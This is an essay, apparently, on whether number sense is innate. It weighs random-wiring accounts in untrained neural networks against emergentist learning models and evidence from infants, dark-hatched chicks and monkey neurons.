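The occurrence of number sense in many species has more than one possible explanation. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, by Zorzi and Testolin, cites evidence that number-selective neurons evolved independently in crows and primates, whose brains have very different anatomies. Independent evolution would suggest that the ability is useful enough to have arisen more than once. The finding in untrained networks also raises the possibility that number tuning appears in almost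 any layered visual system, and that each lineage acquired it as a by-product of seeing.

In 2025 Nieder called the number sense "fundamentally innate". Earlier, in Neuroscience News's *"Number sense" arises from the recognition of visible objects*, he said that it seems to depend on "neural networks formed by vision" rather than on a specialized brain area. These statements are compatible if "innate" means that an animal needs no training on number, but not if it means that the animal has a system dedicated to number.

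### Random wiring as a starting point

Jang and colleagues started from the number-selective neurons found in untrained monkeys and asked how such neurons could arise without learning. Their answer, as KAIST summarizes it, is that innate functions can emerge from the statistical complexity of the feedforward wiring. On this view, number sense is innate in the sense that it is not learned, but no gene has to specify it.

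The proposal would require little genetic information. The five convolutional layers of the original AlexNet have about 2.3 million weights, and genes would need to encode an enormous amount of information to fix each one separately. A random network can be specified by just its layer sizes, its filter sizes and the spread of its weights. A genome could plausibly encode these, and the resulting wiring would differ slightly in each animal.

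*Innate numerosity perception and its roots in early vision* (2025) also describes number perception as innate without treating it as a separate system. This commentary on the 2025 article by Lorenzi, Kobylkov and Vallortigara derives number from the way many animals' visual systems represent images by spatial frequency, the same kind of representation that underlies Fourier power. It relies on the orderly filters of early vision, so it doesn't need random wiring.

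### Inherited architecture and learning

*The Challenge of Modeling the Acquisition of Mathematical Concepts* describes how Dehaene and Changeux's 1993 model hardwired number perception, assuming it is present at birth, while later models learned it. Zorzi and Testolin distinguish two possibilities for what is innate in a model or a brain. Genes could specify representations of number, or they could specify only an architecture and general learning rules, with which the system learns about number from its environment. Zorzi and Testolin favor the second, which they call an emergentist view.

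They accept that the first is possible and illustrate it with simulations by Hope and colleagues. In these, 200 artificial agents searched for food on a 100 × 100 grid whose cells each held 0 to 9 units of food. A small neural network controlled each agent, and the agent's genome determined the network's size and connection strengths. The agents did not learn during their lives. Those that collected food faster were more likely to survive, and their offspring inherited a mixture of the parents' genomes with small mutations.

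After several million rounds, many agents reliably chose the larger of two amounts. Their accuracy showed the distance and size effects, and the activity of some units in their networks rose or fell steadily with quantity. About 20% of the agents still chose at random, because deciding fast was another way to collect food quickly.

These simulations show that selection for foraging can produce networks that are sensitive to quantity from the start. But the agents never had to extract number from an image. A cell with five units of food activated five input units, so differences in size and spacing could not mislead the agent.

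Zorzi and Testolin's own simulations use images of objects. Their network has a fixed first layer of center-surround filters and a second layer that starts with random weights. They tested the network before training the second layer and again after training it on images without number labels.

| Measure | Random second layer | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Weber fraction | about 0.35 | 0.20 |
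| Correct when area, contour and item size agree with number (1:2 ratio) | 99% | 97% |
| Correct when they conflict with number (1:2 ratio) | 65% | 96% |
| Monotonic units | 23 | 62 |
| Number-selective units | 108 | 135 |

With the random second layer, performance was better than chance even on the conflicting pairs, but area, contour and item size strongly influenced the answers. In the simple model used earlier for number and proportion, the untrained network's readout gains 32 percentage points from number and 17 from the other cues. After learning, it gains 46.5 points from number and only 0.5 from the other cues. The number of selective units rose by only a quarter, so counting them would have revealed little of this improvement.

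In the fully connected networks of Testolin, Zou and McClelland, training only the first layer lowered the Weber fraction from about 1.6 to 0.37, almost the same as the 0.35 that Zorzi and Testolin obtained with designed filters. The networks differed in other ways, but the match suggests that the early ability depends more on having good first-layer filters than on whether learning or design produced them. In animals, the cells that resemble these filters seem to develop without sensory experience.

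### How much learning contributes

Testolin and colleagues go further and give experience a central role. They conclude that we may not need to assume animals have a dedicated number system, since general learning can reproduce features that others attribute to one. They allow for some sensitivity to number before training, so they do not claim that an untrained animal has none.

Evidence from chicks hatched in the dark counts against a purely learned number sense, but less strongly against this position. The chicks only had to distinguish 4 from 12, and at that ratio even a completely random fully connected network would support a readout that is right about three times out of four. The position would be harder to defend if animals without visual experience could distinguish 8 from 12.

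Number discrimination improves greatly during childhood. This seems to support learning, but it does not establish how much of the improvement comes from experience. In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compress and reconstruct 50,000 images, each showing 1 to 50 squares. The networks all learned from the same images but had different limits on how much information they could keep about each one, ranging from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

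Networks that could keep more information discriminated number more finely. The largest had a Weber fraction of 0.11, slightly better than the usual adult's. D'Amato and colleagues compare this trend to the improvement in children. If the comparison holds, some of that improvement could come from growth in the brain's capacity rather than more experience. The result still depends on learning, because every network had trained on images in which number was one of the few things that varied.

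### From a possible cause to the actual one

Untrained networks show at most that random wiring is sufficient for number tuning in a simulated system. Brains could acquire the same tuning in another way. The summation model, the random-matrix theory of Hannagan and colleagues, and training on photographs can all produce number-selective units, so finding such units doesn't identify their cause. Advocates of random wiring can reply that, given a sufficient mechanism, we can no longer infer that number neurons in an inexperienced animal must come from genes for number.

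The random-wiring account also makes predictions testable in animals. If it is correct, a brain without visual experience should contain monotonic neurons that feed into the peaked ones through connections of irregular strength. The peaked neurons' preferred numbers should also be distributed as they are in untrained networks. Monkey neurons do favor the ends of the tested range, but Nasr and Nieder found that real neurons represent the middle numbers more evenly than their untrained network did. This difference counts against the account only if it also appears in animals without visual experience, since experience could have evened out the distribution.

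Another mismatch is in the brain pathway involved. Izard, Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene (2008), in *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants*, recorded electrical brain responses in three-month-olds while either the objects in a set or their number changed. The pattern over the scalp suggested that number depends on a dorsal pathway through the parietal cortex, and object identity on a ventral one. Researchers usually use AlexNet to model the ventral pathway. One could reasonably reply that random summation could occur in any layered pathway, but this makes the similarity between AlexNet and the visual system less relevant.

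An image network cannot explain how newborns match shapes to syllables by number, because it has no input for sound. In *The number sense*, Yang and Collignon (2025) describe number sense as "likely innate, surely not visual". Matsushima notes that number has no sense organ of its own, and suggests that number neurons might belong to a process that selects among possible actions. Random connections from two senses to a common layer might produce units tuned to number in both, but no network experiment described here has tested this.

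Newborns and dark-hatched chicks respond to number without feedback, while an untrained network needs a classifier trained on correct answers. Zorzi and Testolin reduced this training to 184 image pairs, similar to the amount of feedback researchers give fish, and the classifier still succeeded on easy ratios, but the newborns and chicks received none. A fairer test would show the network one number repeatedly, as in the infant experiments, and measure how much its responses change when the number changes. This requires no labels, and researchers have proposed ways to simulate such habituation experiments in networks.

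### Random weights in an inherited architecture

An untrained network still has a design. Engineers chose AlexNet's filters, pooling and depth because they work well for recognizing objects. Evolution may have selected the layout of the visual system for similar reasons. Number tuning that arises from such a layout is therefore inherited in one sense, even if every connection is random.

This is a problem for anyone who takes the network as evidence against innateness, but not for Zorzi and Testolin, who think animals inherit an architecture. Kim and colleagues can also accept it, because neither the architecture nor the random weights were chosen to represent number. A nativist could answer that evolution, unlike the engineers, may have favored changes to the architecture partly because they improved number perception. The networks cannot settle this, since an architecture selected for vision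 alone might look much the same as one selected for both vision and number.

AlexNet also differs from a randomly wired brain because it applies each random filter at every position in the image. This is equivalent to thousands of neurons independently growing the same random connections, and real neurons have no known way to copy their connection strengths to one another. Researchers could test whether this matters by repeating the experiment with a separate random filter for each position. The case for random wiring as an explanation of number sense in animals would be stronger if the number-selective units remained, but random wiring alone would not be a plausible explanation if they disappeared.

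### Tuning for many properties

Random networks also contain units selective for many other properties, such as faces and proportions, so tuning for number is weak evidence of a system dedicated to number. The same reasoning may apply to animals. *Face processing in animal models* describes neurons selective for face-like patterns in chicks that had never seen a face. These neurons are in the caudolateral nidopallium, where researchers had also found number neurons.

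Bayes' rule shows how much the evidence weakens:

odds after = odds before × P(tuned neurons, if dedicated) / P(tuned neurons, if not dedicated).

Suppose that a dedicated number system would have a 95% chance of producing tuned neurons, and that someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such a system exists. If a general visual system would have only a 10% chance of producing tuned neurons, finding them raises the probability of a dedicated system to 90%. If a general system would have an 80% chance, the probability rises only to 54%. These percentages are invented, but they show why untrained networks matter to the debate even if brains do not work like AlexNet.

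If the number-selective units in random networks mostly respond to contour or dot size, as the statistical criticism suggests, these networks are weaker evidence that general visual systems produce real number neurons, and the animal recordings regain some of their weight. But neurophysiologists use the same ANOVA criterion, usually with few trials, so some recorded neurons may also depend on properties other than number that the test missed.

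Defenders of a dedicated number system can cite behavior as well as tuned neurons. Dark-hatched chicks acted on a change in number the first time they saw anything, and newborns looked longer at matching numbers. Something in these animals connects number to behavior, and an untrained network has no equivalent. Opponents can reply that animals may respond this way to many kinds of quantity, as newborns do when they associate number with length and duration. If so, the innate system could be one for magnitude in general rather than for number specifically.

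Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues suggest single-cell recordings as a next step, and such recordings in dark-hatched chicks would help to decide between these views. Researchers would need to count the neurons selective for number, total area, contour and density, and compare the proportions with those in untrained networks tested on the same images. A clear excess of number-selective neurons in the chicks would favor a dedicated system, especially if the untrained networks showed no such excess.
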